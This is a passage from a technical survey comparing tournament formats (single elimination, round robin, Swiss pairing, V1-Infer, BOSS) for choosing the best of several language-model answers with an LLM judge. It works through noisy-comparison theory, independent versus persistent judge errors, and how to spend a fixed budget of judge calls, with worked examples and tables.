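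A model that gives each candidate a single strength also can't represent a judge that consistently misjudges one pair. It treats each wrong verdict as an unlikely result, and the errors may affect the estimated strengths of other candidates too.

### Two cases in which the formats disagree

Neither of Chen and colleagues' assumptions implies the other. They show this with two examples in which a model writes answer A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%, and only A is correct. Identical answers each win half their matches against one another.

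| | A loses to a trap | A wins narrowly |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that A beats B | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Probability that A beats C | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Probability that B beats C | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| True win rate of A (correct) | **0.72** | 0.58 |
| True win rate of B | 0.52 | **0.72** |
| True win rate of C | 0.42 | 0.40 |

In the first example, the judge tends to prefer B, a wrong answer, to A, the correct one. This violates the knockout assumption, but A still has the highest win rate by far because it nearly always beats the common answer C. A large enough league will almost certainly return A.

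In a bracket, by contrast, each round multiplies an answer's share of the surviving candidates by twice its win rate against those survivors. With one call per match, a bracket of eight returns A 50% of the time, and a bracket of 64 returns it 63%. By then C has almost disappeared, and most of A's remaining opponents are copies of B. With more rounds, A does worse. It wins only 49% of brackets of 1,024, and its share eventually falls to zero.

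In the second example, the judge prefers the correct answer, A, to each wrong one 60% of the time. This satisfies the knockout assumption, so a large enough bracket will almost always return A. The league fails because B beats C 90% of the time and C makes up most of the pool. The more opponents each candidate has, the more reliably the league returns B.

In this example, a bracket's advantage appears only when there are many answers. With one call per match, A wins 31% of brackets of eight, 44% of brackets of 64 and 64% of brackets of 1,024. B is the most likely winner in a bracket of eight, at 47%. More calls per match would help A, because the majority of calls would favour it more often.

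The league fails in the second example because it averages individual calls. A round robin that decides each match by the majority of many calls and then uses the Copeland score would return A, since the majority would almost always be right and the guarantee from Hanneke and colleagues would apply. In a large pool, this method also works in the first example, where A beats every copy of C and loses only to the less common B. But if B made up 60% of the pool and C only 20%, A would lose most of its matches, and the Copeland score would choose B.

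### Near-copies of weak answers

A candidate's win rate depends on which other candidates are in the pool. In the second example, B beats C more often than A does, so each extra copy of C raises B's win rate relative to A's. If A and B are equally common, B overtakes A once C makes up more than a quarter of the pool.

When a model makes the same mistake in many answers, the candidate that best exposes that mistake wins many easy comparisons, even if it contains a subtler mistake of its own. The full Bradley–Terry model doesn't solve this problem, because in a complete round robin it ranks candidates by win rate.

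Grouping the solutions by final answer, which can protect a bracket from near-copies, also helps in a round robin. Yao and colleagues describe a version that averages the judge's preferences over all pairs of solutions from two groups, then adds up each group's averages against the others, so ten copies of C count no more than one. In the second example, this reduces B's lead but doesn't remove it. Against the other two answers, A scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and B scores 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3.

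However, ignoring how many solutions agree can lower accuracy. Yao and colleagues tested several rules on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The solutions came from the weakest models in a public collection, and GPT-OSS-20B was the judge. Copeland, Elo and Bradley–Terry ranked the distinct final answers using the same comparisons. The rule in the last column sums the group averages and also includes a score for each individual solution, so an answer reached by more solutions can score higher. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

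| Number of models | Majority vote | Copeland | Elo | Bradley–Terry | Group averages plus individual scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19.6 | 26.7 | 24.3 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| 5 | 29.5 | 34.3 | 32.0 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10 | 43.0 | 59.3 | 46.3 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| 15 | 54.7 | 69.2 | 48.7 | 76.3 | 74.0 |
| 20 | 71.5 | 70.8 | 52.7 | 70.7 | 84.3 |
| 30 | 83.3 | 63.7 | 44.7 | 60.7 | 91.7 |

Copeland and Bradley–Terry were close on average, at 54.0% and 55.2%. Elo was the worst of the three in every row, probably because Yao and colleagues processed the results only once, with very large updates, which gives the last few comparisons too much influence. *Reward Reasoning Model* also converts round-robin results into Elo ratings and found them slightly more accurate than a knockout, so Elo's poor results here may not generalize.

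Going from 20 to 30 models improved majority voting by 12 points, but Copeland fell by 7 and Bradley–Terry by 10, even though the added models were stronger. This is probably because more models also produce more distinct wrong answers, and each one counts as much as an answer that dozens of solutions share. When every pair has been compared, Bradley–Terry ranks answers by their average preference, so the 31 points by which it trails the last column must come mostly from the individual scores, which again give answers credit for being shared by many solutions.

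## Swiss pairing: matching candidates with similar records

A round robin fixes its whole schedule in advance, so many of its matches involve candidates that have already lost several times. A Swiss tournament sets each round's pairs using the results so far. Csató and Sziklai (2026), in *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system*, trace the format to the Swiss teacher Julius Müller and an 1895 chess tournament. Organisers in chess, bridge, Go and e-sports still use it to rank many players in a few rounds.

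### Pairing rules and tie-breaks

1. The first round pairs the candidates at random.
2. Each later round groups the candidates by number of wins and pairs them within their group. If a group has an odd number, one candidate plays someone from a neighbouring group.
3. No two candidates meet twice.
4. The tournament stops after a fixed number of rounds, and the candidate with the most wins is the winner.

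If the number of candidates is odd, one gets a bye. In chess, the bye goes to the lowest-ranked player who hasn't had one yet (Führlich, Cseh and Lenzner, 2021, *Improving Ranking Quality and Fairness in Swiss-System Chess Tournaments*). After the first round, byes therefore seldom help a leading candidate, unlike in a knockout.

Ties are common because there are few rounds. The Buchholz score breaks them by adding the wins of a candidate's opponents, which rewards a hard schedule. The Sonneborn–Berger score adds the wins of the opponents the candidate beat and half the wins of those it drew with. The International Chess Federation defines 14 tie-breaks, and organisers draw lots if none of them breaks the tie.

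### Eight candidates in three rounds

Suppose A is the only correct candidate among eight, and the judge wrongly prefers C to A. This table lists the winner of each match first.

| Round | Matches |
|---|---|
| 1 | A–F, B–H, C–E, D–G |
| 2 | C–A and B–D (one win each), E–H and F–G (no wins) |
| 3 | B–C (two wins each), A–E and D–F (one win each), G–H (no wins) |

In the third round, A could have played D or E but not F, because A and F had already met. The final standings are:

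| Candidate | Wins | Buchholz score |
|---|---|---|
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 6 |
| D | 2 | 5 |
| A (correct) | 2 | 4 |
| F | 1 | 5 |
| E | 1 | 4 |
| G | 1 | 3 |
| H | 0 | 5 |

B wins the tournament. A stayed in after losing to C and won its next match, but it could no longer finish first.

### The knockout inside the tournament

B won by beating H, D and C. Those matches belong to an ordinary knockout bracket, made up of the four matches of round 1, then C–A and B–D, then B–C. The other five matches did not affect who won.

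The same thing happens whenever n is a power of two, no match is drawn, candidates with equal records always meet, and there are exactly log₂ n rounds. In each round the unbeaten candidates play one another, so half of them lose. Two unbeaten candidates can't have met before, since one of them would have lost, so the ban on rematches never prevents them from being paired. After log₂ n rounds only one candidate is unbeaten. Every other candidate has lost at least once and so has fewer wins, which means tie-breaks aren't needed to pick the winner.

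The matches between unbeaten candidates number n/2 + n/4 + … + 1 = n − 1, out of (n/2) log₂ n in total.

| Candidates | Matches in the Swiss tournament | Matches that affect the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 7 |
| 16 | 32 | 15 |
| 64 | 192 | 63 |

If the pairing within each group is random, the hidden bracket is random too, so each candidate has the same chance of winning as in a randomly drawn knockout. A lone correct candidate among eight, with a match accuracy of 0.8, again wins with probability 0.512. The Swiss tournament uses 12 matches to reach the same selection accuracy as a knockout with 7.

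Guan and Du ran a Swiss tournament of this kind with eight candidates and three rounds, using a coin flip to break tied votes. On the legal-move chess task with GPT-5.2's candidates, it scored 70.33% and single elimination scored 70.00%, a difference of one problem.

Swiss pairing decides last place much as a knockout decides first, because the candidates without a win also keep meeting until only one of them remains. Csató and Sziklai cite a 2020 result by Dinh and colleagues that if the stronger player always wins, three rounds among eight players get the first and last places right, but not necessarily the middle ones. In the example above, only the A–E and D–F matches are between candidates from the middle of the table.

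### Extra rounds and other scoring rules

A Swiss tournament selects better than a knockout only if it runs more rounds, records finer results than a win or a loss, or uses a different rule to choose the winner.

Suppose the example continues for a fourth round. B has already played C and D, so A is the only opponent with two wins that it can still meet. If A beats B, D beats C, E beats G and F beats H, then A, B and D all have three wins. Their Buchholz scores are 9, 8 and 8, so A wins and the system returns the correct answer. If C had beaten D instead, A and C would have tied on 10, and C would have won the tie-break because it beat A in their direct match.

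A fourth round gives a second chance to a candidate that has lost, but it also gives the unbeaten candidate another chance to lose. Suppose one of eight candidates is correct and wins each match with probability q, and the incorrect candidates are evenly matched. To keep the calculation short, suppose also that rematches are allowed and ties are broken at random.

With probability q³ the correct candidate is unbeaten after three rounds. It then wins the tournament outright with probability q, or loses the match and shares first place with two others. With probability 3q²(1−q) it has one loss. A third of the time it meets the unbeaten candidate and has to beat it. Otherwise it has to win its own match while the unbeaten candidate loses, which happens half the time. Either way, the best it can reach is a three-way tie. Its total chance is

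q³[q + (1−q)/3] + 3q²(1−q) · q[1/9 + 1/9] = q³,

which is exactly what it was after three rounds. The same method gives the figure for five rounds below. Seven rounds without rematches cover all 28 pairs, so they are a complete round robin.

| Rounds | Matches | Chance that the correct candidate wins (q = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 0.512 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.512 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.573 |
| 7, without rematches | 28 | about 0.65 |

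A good tie-break could improve the figures for four and five rounds. Still, the extra rounds seem to require too many matches, since double elimination gives the same candidate about a 0.66 chance of winning with 14 or 15 matches if the errors are random.

Csató and Sziklai simulated a similar case, with one strong chess team and fifteen weaker teams of equal strength. The strong team won 71.5% of its matches and drew 18.4%. They varied the number of rounds from three to nine, and the strong team was more likely to win the longer tournaments.

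They also compared scoring rules. A chess team match consists of four games, and organisers can count matches won or add up individual game results. Counting games gave the best trade-offs between finding the strongest team and keeping the winner uncertain until the last round. The equivalent in best-of-n selection is to count the votes within each match, so that a 5–0 win is worth more than a 3–2 win. A selection system doesn't need suspense, so it can skip the last round and save the judge calls if the leader can no longer be caught.

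With four candidates, a Swiss tournament offers no middle ground between a knockout and a round robin. Two rounds include every match of a knockout, and three rounds without rematches cover all six pairs. Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction*, use three rounds to choose among four research hypotheses. Two judges read each pair in both orders, and a hypothesis earns half a point per vote. They call this a Swiss tournament, but it is in effect a round robin that picks the candidate with the highest average win rate.

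### When the whole ranking matters

The matches outside the hidden knockout are useful for producing a full ranking. Csató and Sziklai cite earlier simulations with 32 players in which the Swiss system balanced accurate ranking and few matches better than other popular formats. The derivation above concerns only first place, so it doesn't conflict with that finding.

Many uses of Swiss pairing with language-model judges are of this type. In *PSYCHEPASS*, Chen and colleagues ranked twelve models that act as counsellors, using four rounds that covered 24 of the 66 pairs. The ranking was highly consistent with one from a full round robin. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) ranks N players in a debate tournament of log₂ N rounds, rounded up. It settles each match by adding the log-probabilities that the judge assigns to each side in four versions of the debate, which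 nearly rules out draws. The winner gets one point however close the match was. ArenaRL's Swiss variant also produced a ranking for training.

*SABER-MATH* (Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues, 2026) ranked 150 problems by their relevance to a given mathematics problem, and did this for 1,000 problems. Each ranking used 20 rounds, well over log₂ n, and took about 1,500 judge calls instead of the 11,175 needed to compare every pair. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the results ordered about 700 of the 11,175 pairs differently from a ranking based on every comparison.

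The procedure starts pairing at the bottom of the table, so the leaders are paired last and are the most likely to get an opponent far below them or none at all. That may matter little for a full ranking, but a system that needs only the winner would do better to start at the top.

### V1-Infer

Singh and colleagues adapted Swiss pairing to best-of-n selection in V1-Infer, an algorithm they published in March 2026. The model that wrote the solutions also judges them. The budget is one, two or three comparisons per candidate, with one judge call each, so sixteen candidates get 16, 32 or 48 comparisons out of a possible 120. The algorithm works as follows:

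1. Every candidate starts with a score μ of 0.5.
2. After each comparison, the score becomes the rating-weighted win rate described earlier, μ = Σwv / Σw. Here v is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and w is the gap between the two 1-to-10 ratings divided by 9, with a minimum of 0.1.
3. In the coverage phase, the first pairs are random. Candidates that have faced fewer than two different opponents then meet the new opponent whose score is closest to their own.
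4. In the refinement phase, the algorithm sorts the candidates by score. Starting at the top, it pairs each one with whichever of the next eight has the closest score, and it repeats this until the budget runs out.
5. The candidate with the highest score wins.

The coverage phase keeps one unlucky early result from deciding a candidate's rank. It takes about one comparison per candidate, so the smallest budget leaves almost no comparisons for refinement. But the second coverage round already works like a Swiss round. After a single comparison, every score is 1, 0.5 or 0 regardless of the ratings, so winners face other winners.

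V1-Infer can also choose its winner as a knockout would. An unbeaten candidate has a weighted win rate of 1, whatever the weights. With sixteen candidates and no equal ratings, the unbeaten ones keep meeting until only one remains after four rounds of eight comparisons. Those 32 comparisons use the whole middle budget, and 17 of them have no effect on the winner. With the smallest budget, four unbeaten candidates tie for first.

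The weights affect the winner only if some ratings are equal or there are more than four rounds. Equal ratings are likely when both solutions look correct. A tie lowers a candidate's score only slightly, because it has the minimum weight. A candidate that wins one comparison by six points and ties another has a score of (0.667 + 0.05)/0.767 = 0.93.

The largest budget adds about two more rounds, after which the size of the wins can matter. Suppose X and Y each finish with five wins and one loss. X's winning margins add up to 20 rating points and it lost by 1, so its score is 20/21 = 0.95. Y's winning margins add up to 16 and it lost by 4, so its score is 16/20 = 0.80. X wins even if it lost early and Y was unbeaten until the last round.

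Singh and colleagues tested the pairing rule against random pairing on the 131 problems of LiveCodeBench v6, using GPT-OSS-20B and the largest budget. V1-Infer chose a correct program on 100 problems (76.3%) and random pairing on 95 (72.5%). A difference of five problems is weak evidence. Even if V1-Infer did better on five problems and worse on none, two equally good methods would split five such problems that unevenly, in one direction or the other, one time in sixteen. Random pairing also doesn't guarantee each candidate at least two opponents, so part of the gain may come from the coverage phase rather than from matching neighbours.

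Georgiev and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. In 200 cases, two of them judged which of two problems was more relevant. The Swiss ranking agreed with these judgments 78.0% of the time, compared with 75.6% for a ranking from equally many rounds of random pairs and 79.0% for a ranking from all pairs. The advantage over random pairs is again only about five cases.

### Are close matches the most informative?

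Singh et al. and Georgiev et al. both justify their pairing by saying that close matches are the most informative. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one verdict gives about the difference in strength between two candidates is P(1−P), where P is the probability that the first one wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one candidate wins 90% of the time.

Simulated chess tournaments give some reason to doubt that players with the same score should be paired with their nearest neighbours in rating. Führlich and colleagues tested several pairing systems. In a group of eight players with equal scores, ranked by their ratings from before the tournament, Monrad pairs neighbours (1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8) and Burstein pairs opposites (1–8, 2–7, 3–6, 4–5). Burstein produced the most accurate final rankings and Monrad the least accurate, behind even random pairing within the group.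 All the systems matched players with equal scores first, so the results don't count against Swiss pairing in general. They also concern the whole ranking, not just first place, and rely on earlier ratings, which V1-Infer doesn't have.

Führlich and colleagues also cite a method that chooses pairs to maximise the information gained about the players' skill. It did better than random and Swiss pairing in tournaments of at least 16 rounds, but V1-Infer's largest budget allows about six.

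The information formula also assumes that every verdict is a fresh draw from P, which is false when the judge's errors are persistent. For example, among sixteen candidates, A is correct and X is a convincing wrong answer. The judge prefers both to all fourteen others. It gives the same verdict every time it compares A with X, and that verdict favours A with probability *a*.

A Swiss tournament of at least four rounds always brings A and X together, because both stay unbeaten until they meet. The correct answer then wins with probability *a*. A random choice of 48 of the 120 pairs includes A–X only 40% of the time. Otherwise both candidates almost certainly finish unbeaten, and a coin flip picks between them. The correct answer wins with probability 0.4*a* + 0.3. The advantage of Swiss pairing is therefore

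*a* − (0.4*a* + 0.3) = 0.3(2*a* − 1).

If the judge is right on 90% of close pairs, Swiss pairing gains 24 percentage points over random pairing. At 66% it gains about 10 points, and at 50%, which is chance, it gains nothing. Below 50% it does worse than random pairing, because it ensures that close matches are played and the judge gets most of them wrong.

The available measurements suggest that judges are usually right about closely matched pairs, though less often than on other pairs. Landesberg's judge was right on 66.3% of the pairs with the smallest differences in quality. In the test by Georgiev and colleagues, the judge agreed with people on 78.0% of all pairs and on 86.3% of pairs at least 50 places apart in the ranking. If their 200 cases were typical of all pairs, agreement was only about 66% for problems fewer than 25 places apart. Some of those pairs may have no clear answer,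 since the two human annotators agreed on only 15 of the 20 cases they both judged.

These averages can hide pairs that the judge consistently gets wrong, and rematches make such errors worse. Singh and colleagues say the refinement phase chooses among pairs that haven't met, but their pseudocode ranks pairs by score gap and uses earlier meetings only to break ties. Two leaders with close scores can therefore meet again. A rematch may correct a random error, but a persistent one then counts twice. A correct candidate that has won by a total of 16 points and lost once by 4 has a score of 0.80. Losing to the same opponent by 4 again lowers it to 0.67. Under the chess rule against rematches, that call would be used to compare the candidate with a different opponent.

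## How to spend a fixed number of comparisons

The formats require different numbers of matches, and the difference grows with the pool. Going from 8 candidates to 64 takes 9 times as many matches in single elimination and 72 times as many in a round robin. The table gives the number of matches, followed by the number of successive rounds if all the matches in a round run at once.

| Format | 8 candidates | 16 candidates | 64 candidates |
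|---|---|---|---|
| Single elimination | 7 in 3 rounds | 15 in 4 rounds | 63 in 6 rounds |
| Double elimination | 14–15 in 6–7 rounds | 30–31 in 8–9 rounds | 126–127 in 12–13 rounds |
| Swiss, log₂ n rounds | 12 in 3 rounds | 32 in 4 rounds | 192 in 6 rounds |
| Round robin | 28 in 1 round | 120 in 1 round | 2,016 in 1 round |

Showing each pair in both orders doubles the number of judge calls, and a vote among m judges multiplies it by m. Guan and Du use ten calls per match. At that rate, single elimination takes 70 calls for eight candidates and 630 for 64, and a round robin takes 280 for eight and 20,160 for 64.

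### Tokens and waiting time

Each comparison is also longer than a call that judges one solution, because it includes two. Let t be the length of the task, s the average length of a solution and k the number of judges. Approving n candidates one at a time uses nk(t + s) input tokens. Single elimination, with each pair judged in both orders, uses 2(n−1)k(t + 2s). For eight candidates with long solutions and a short task, single elimination uses about 3.5 times as many tokens, and Guan and Du put the limit for larger pools at about four. If the task is very long, such as a question about a whole book, the ratio for eight candidates is closer to 1.75.

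For example, with a task of 500 tokens and solutions of 4,000 tokens each, the judge reads 8,500 tokens per call. That comes to 595,000 tokens over the 70 calls and 2.4 million over the 280 calls of a round robin. The eight solutions themselves total 32,000 tokens. Providers usually charge less for reading a token than for writing one, but judging the solutions can still cost more than generating them.

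*BOSS* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces how much the judge reads and writes in each comparison. It cuts long solutions short but keeps the line with the final answer, and it limits the judge's reply to the letter A or B. Shortening a solution may remove the step with the mistake, and a judge that replies with one letter has no room to work through the solutions.

With enough machines, a round robin finishes sooner than a knockout. Chen and colleagues calculate that a knockout among n candidates then takes the time to write one candidate plus log₂ n judge calls, because all the votes in a round can run at once. A round robin adds only one judge call to the writing time. If a call takes 30 seconds, judging 64 candidates takes three minutes in a knockout and 30 seconds in a round robin.

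Running all the round-robin comparisons at once requires 2,016 simultaneous calls. If the system can run only 32 at a time, the round robin needs 63 batches and takes over half an hour, while the knockout still takes three minutes.

### Four candidates and six calls

Suppose one of four candidates is the best and wins each of its judge calls with probability 0.7. The other three are evenly matched, and all calls are independent.

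As shown earlier, a bracket and a round robin with random tie-breaks then give the best candidate the same chance of winning, 0.7² = 0.49. The bracket uses three calls and the round robin uses six, so the round robin's three extra calls don't improve that chance.

A better tie-break would not help. If a particular candidate with w wins is the best, the probability of the six verdicts is 0.7ʷ × 0.3³⁻ʷ × 0.5³. This depends only on w, so candidates with equal wins are equally likely to be the best. With one verdict per pair, no rule can pick the best candidate with probability above 0.49.

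Extra calls do help if they go to repeated votes within a bracket.

| Votes in each semi-final | Votes in the final | Total calls | Chance that the best candidate wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.490 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.549 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 0.549 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 0.586 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 0.615 |
| 3 | 5 | 11 | 0.656 |

With five calls, three of them in the final, the best candidate wins with probability 0.7 × 0.784 = 0.549. Using three calls in each semi-final and one in the final gives the same probability but takes two more calls. Both semi-finals need the extra votes because nobody knows which one has the best candidate.

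Now suppose the errors are persistent, and the judge's fixed verdict on each of the best candidate's matches is right with probability 0.7. Every row of the table then falls to 0.49. No procedure can exceed that figure, because the round robin already collects a verdict on every pair. The bracket reaches it with three calls.

In larger pools, the best way to use the comparisons depends on which of the two kinds of error occurs. The next table is for eight candidates, where the best wins each judge call with probability 0.8 and the others are evenly matched.

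| Format | Calls | Independent errors | Persistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket, one vote per match | 7 | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| Bracket with 3, 5 and 5 votes per match in successive rounds | 27 | 0.795 | 0.512 |
| Round robin, one vote per match | 28 | about 0.65 | about 0.65 |

Real judges make both independent errors and persistent ones, which recur when the same pair is judged again. If the errors are independent, repeated votes in a bracket are a much better use of about 28 calls, but if they are persistent, those calls should go to matches against new opponents.

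### More votes in later rounds

Long before language models, computer scientists studied how to find the largest of n numbers when each comparison may be wrong. The obvious method is to repeat every comparison until it is almost certainly right. To keep the total failure rate below Q, each of the n−1 comparisons needs a failure rate of about Q/n, which takes on the order of log(n/Q) repetitions. The method therefore uses on the order of n log(n/Q) comparisons in total.

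*Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) proves that n log(1/Q) comparisons, up to a constant factor, are enough to find the best of n candidates with error probability at most Q, and that no method can do better. For a fixed Q, the average number of comparisons per candidate therefore doesn't have to grow with the pool. Sorting the whole list takes more comparisons, on the order of n log(n/Q).

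One of their methods is a knockout, which they compare to the NBA championship. Each match has one game in the first round, three in the second, five in the third, and so on. The number of matches halves each round, so few matches are long and the total stays below 3n games. Here is the effect for 64 candidates, where the best again wins each call with probability 0.8.

| Votes per match | Calls | Chance that the best candidate wins |
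|---|---|---|
| 1 in every round | 63 | 0.262 |
| 3 in every round | 189 | 0.517 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 | 177 | 0.632 |

The rising schedule does better than three votes in every round and uses fewer judge calls. As the pool grows, its success rate levels off at about 0.62, while the rates for the other two schedules fall towards zero. Multiplying the votes in every round by a constant times log(1/Q) reduces the failure rate to Q.

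In sport, this schedule is slow because a team can play only one game at a time. Feige and colleagues therefore designed a faster tournament in which losing candidates move down a tree and can climb back up. But a language-model system can put the same answer into eleven calls at once, so the rising schedule still takes six rounds for 64 candidates.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, found the constant that Feige and colleagues had left open. If each call is right with probability *a*, the number of calls needed for a very small failure rate δ is close to

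n ln(1/δ) / D, where D = (2*a* − 1) ln(*a*/(1−*a*)).

They also proved that a procedure averaging m calls must fail at least ¼e^(−mD/n) of the time on some inputs. To guarantee a 95% chance of picking the best of eight candidates, any format therefore needs an average of at least 16 calls if *a* is 0.8, 38 if it is 0.7, 159 if it is 0.6 and 642 if it is 0.55. Improving the judge can save far more calls than improving the schedule.

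Their method for approaching the limit first finds the best of a small random sample. It then filters the other candidates by comparing each with that one, and holds a tournament among those that appear to be better. The filtering uses nearly all the calls. ArenaRL's anchor has a similar role, but ArenaRL doesn't check that its anchor is strong. With only eight or sixteen candidates, a sample small enough to need few comparisons would probably not contain a strong one.

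### Candidates that are almost equally good

A fixed number of comparisons per match can be too many for an easy match and too few for a close one. In *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017) limit the comparisons used on close matches by accepting any candidate that wins at least a share ½ − ε of comparisons against the true best. Their algorithm, KNOCKOUT, finds such a candidate among n with probability at least 1 − δ. It uses on the order of (n/ε²) log(1/δ) comparisons, which is optimal up to a constant factor.

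The algorithm is a randomly drawn knockout in which a match ends when one side has a convincing lead or the match reaches its limit on judge calls. In round i, the best remaining candidate may be worse than the previous best by at most cε/2^(i/3), where c = 2^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 0.26. These margins add up to at most ε. The limit on calls per match rises by a factor of at least 1.6 each round to allow for the shrinking margin, but the number of matches halves, so the total number of calls stays proportional to n.

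The guarantee needs independent calls and a true ranking of the candidates. It also needs two conditions on the margins. Let g(i, j) be the amount by which i's chance of beating j exceeds ½. For any three candidates ranked i, j, k from best to worst:

- Strong stochastic transitivity requires g(i, k) to be at least as large as both g(i, j) and g(j, k). The best of the three must beat the worst at least as reliably as it beats the middle one.
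- The stochastic triangle inequality requires g(i, k) to be no larger than g(i, j) + g(j, k). Small losses in successive rounds then can't add up to a large one.

A judge can easily break the first condition. In the earlier trap example, B beat A 60% of the time and A beat C 90% of the time. Transitivity would require B to beat C at least 90% of the time, but B did so only 50% of the time. Falahatgar and colleagues cite proofs that, without any conditions on the probabilities, finding the best candidate takes on the order of n² comparisons. A round robin also takes on the order of n² comparisons, so a bracket's ability to find the best answer with far fewer depends on the judge's probabilities meeting such conditions.

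The guarantee also requires too many judge calls to be practical. With ε and δ both at 0.1, a first-round match can take up to about 4,300 calls, and it takes 19 even if the judge picks the same answer every time. A near-best candidate may also be incorrect. If the judge prefers a correct answer to a convincing wrong one only 55% of the time, ε has to be below 0.05 to exclude the wrong answer, and halving ε quadruples the number of calls.

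Ren, Liu and Shroff (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, make the same assumptions but look for the exact best candidate, without knowing in advance how close its rivals are. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons needed to eliminate a rival is proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the amount by which the best candidate's chance of beating that rival exceeds ½. Suppose the best of eight candidates beats one rival 60% of the time and the other six 90% of the time. The total is then proportional to 100 + 6 × 6.25 = 137.5, compared with 700 for a method that treats every rival as if it were as close as the closest one.

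### When each pair has only one verdict

All of these methods assume that repeating a comparison gives new information. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, studied the case where each pair can be compared only once. They assume each verdict is right with probability at least ½ + γ, independently of the other pairs.

No method can then recover the true order with certainty. If the judge is equally accurate on every pair, the top two candidates are equally likely to beat each candidate below them, so only their direct match can show which is better. If the judge gets that match wrong, no other comparison can reveal the error.

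Braverman and Mossel proved that, with high probability, the ranking of n candidates that contradicts the fewest verdicts puts each one within a constant times log n places of its true position. An algorithm can find such a ranking with O(n log n) comparisons. If enough correct candidates are above all the incorrect ones in the true ranking, the one placed first is therefore likely to be correct, even if it isn't the best. The constants in the proof are too large for the bound to be useful with eight or sixteen candidates.

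The theorem fits persistent errors better than methods that rely on repeating comparisons do, but it still assumes that errors on different pairs are independent. A convincing wrong answer breaks this assumption, because whatever makes the judge prefer it to one correct answer will probably have the same effect with others. Braverman and Mossel note that they can relax the assumption if each verdict is still more likely right than wrong given all the others. A judge that has already been misled by the same argument several times may not meet that condition either.

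### When to stop asking

*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) distinguishes two versions of the problem. In the first, the required confidence is fixed and the goal is to find how many comparisons it takes, as in the bounds above. In the second, the number of comparisons is fixed and the goal is to make the error as small as possible. A system with a set budget faces the second version, but it can still use fewer judge calls on easy matches and more on close ones.

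A simple rule is to keep asking the judge about a pair until one candidate leads by three votes. If each call is right 70% of the time, this rule picks the better candidate 92.7% of the time and takes 6.4 calls on average. A majority vote with a fixed number of calls needs eleven for about the same accuracy. The rule works less well if the judge's accuracy varies between pairs.

| Accuracy of one call on the pair | Accuracy of the match | Average calls |
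|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9999 | 3.3 |
| 0.70 | 0.927 | 6.4 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 9.0 |
| 0.45 | 0.354 | 8.8 |
| 0 (persistent error) | 0 | 3.0 |

The rule stops quickly when the judge consistently prefers the wrong answer, so it wastes few calls on those pairs. It uses the most calls on pairs where the judge is close to guessing. In some of these pairs both answers are correct, so the result doesn't matter, and in others the judge slightly favors the wrong answer. A limit on the number of calls, like the one in KNOCKOUT, prevents the worst waste.

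Making the calls one at a time also makes the user wait. A compromise is to make three calls at once and add two more only if the first three disagree. The result is always the same as a majority vote of five calls, because three matching votes are already a majority of five. At 70% accuracy, this takes an average of 4.3 calls instead of five, in at most two steps.

### More candidates, more votes or more opponents

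Using more calls for judging also leaves fewer for generating candidates. Chen and colleagues count one call to write each of the n candidates and K calls to judge each match, so a knockout uses n + K(n−1) calls. The next table compares ways to use about 60 calls when each candidate is correct with probability 0.3 and each judge call is right with probability 0.7. It uses the earlier round-by-round formula for single elimination.

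| Candidates | Votes per match | Total calls | Correct answer, independent errors | Correct answer, persistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 63 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| 16 | 3 | 61 | 0.817 | 0.676 |
| 16 | 1, 3, 5 and 7 by round | 53 | 0.848 | 0.676 |
| 8 | 7 | 57 | 0.814 | 0.578 |
| 4 | 19 | 61 | 0.730 | 0.479 |

When errors are independent, the plan with sixteen candidates and a rising number of votes does best, even though it uses fewer calls than the alternatives. When errors are persistent, the best plan is to sample as many candidates as possible and ask the judge once about each pair. The last column assumes that errors on different pairs are unrelated, so it leaves out the risk, described earlier, that a larger pool contains an answer that always fools the judge.

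Chen and colleagues used four judge calls per match for most models and two for GPT-4o and QwQ-32B, breaking ties at random. An even number of independent calls is no more accurate than one fewer, so they could have used three calls and one call instead, cutting the number of calls by a quarter for most models and by half for the other two.

Adding opponents helps when the judge's errors vary from pair to pair, but average win rates can take many comparisons to separate the leaders. In an example from Ren and colleagues, the judge prefers the better of any two candidates two thirds of the time. The average win rates of the top two differ by only 1/(3(n−1)) with n candidates, or 2.2 percentage points with sixteen. In their direct match, the better one is still preferred two thirds of the time, so a few more votes on that match help much more than another round against weak opponents.

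A partial schedule may be enough to find the winner. *HumorRank* (2026) ranked nine language models by how funny their writing was, using a full round robin of 36 pairs per prompt and Swiss schedules of 12 and 8 pairs. Agreement between the rankings from two judge models, on a scale where 1 means identical, averaged 0.889 with all 36 pairs, 0.861 with 12 and 0.806 with 8. But GPT-5 came first under every schedule, on both sets of prompts and with both judges. Using fewer pairs mainly changed the middle of the ranking, which doesn't affect best-of-n selection. These rankings combined results over many prompts, though, and a single task gives much less evidence about its candidates.

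BOSS decides during the run whether to generate or to judge. Its budget is a fixed number of tokens per question, and every token that the model reads or writes counts. After each new candidate, it chooses among three actions:

1. It returns the most common answer if that answer has a large enough share of the candidates and a large enough lead over the next one.
2. It starts judging if recent candidates have added few new answers, at least two different answers exist and it can afford a comparison.
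3. Otherwise it generates another candidate, or returns the most common answer if it can't afford one.

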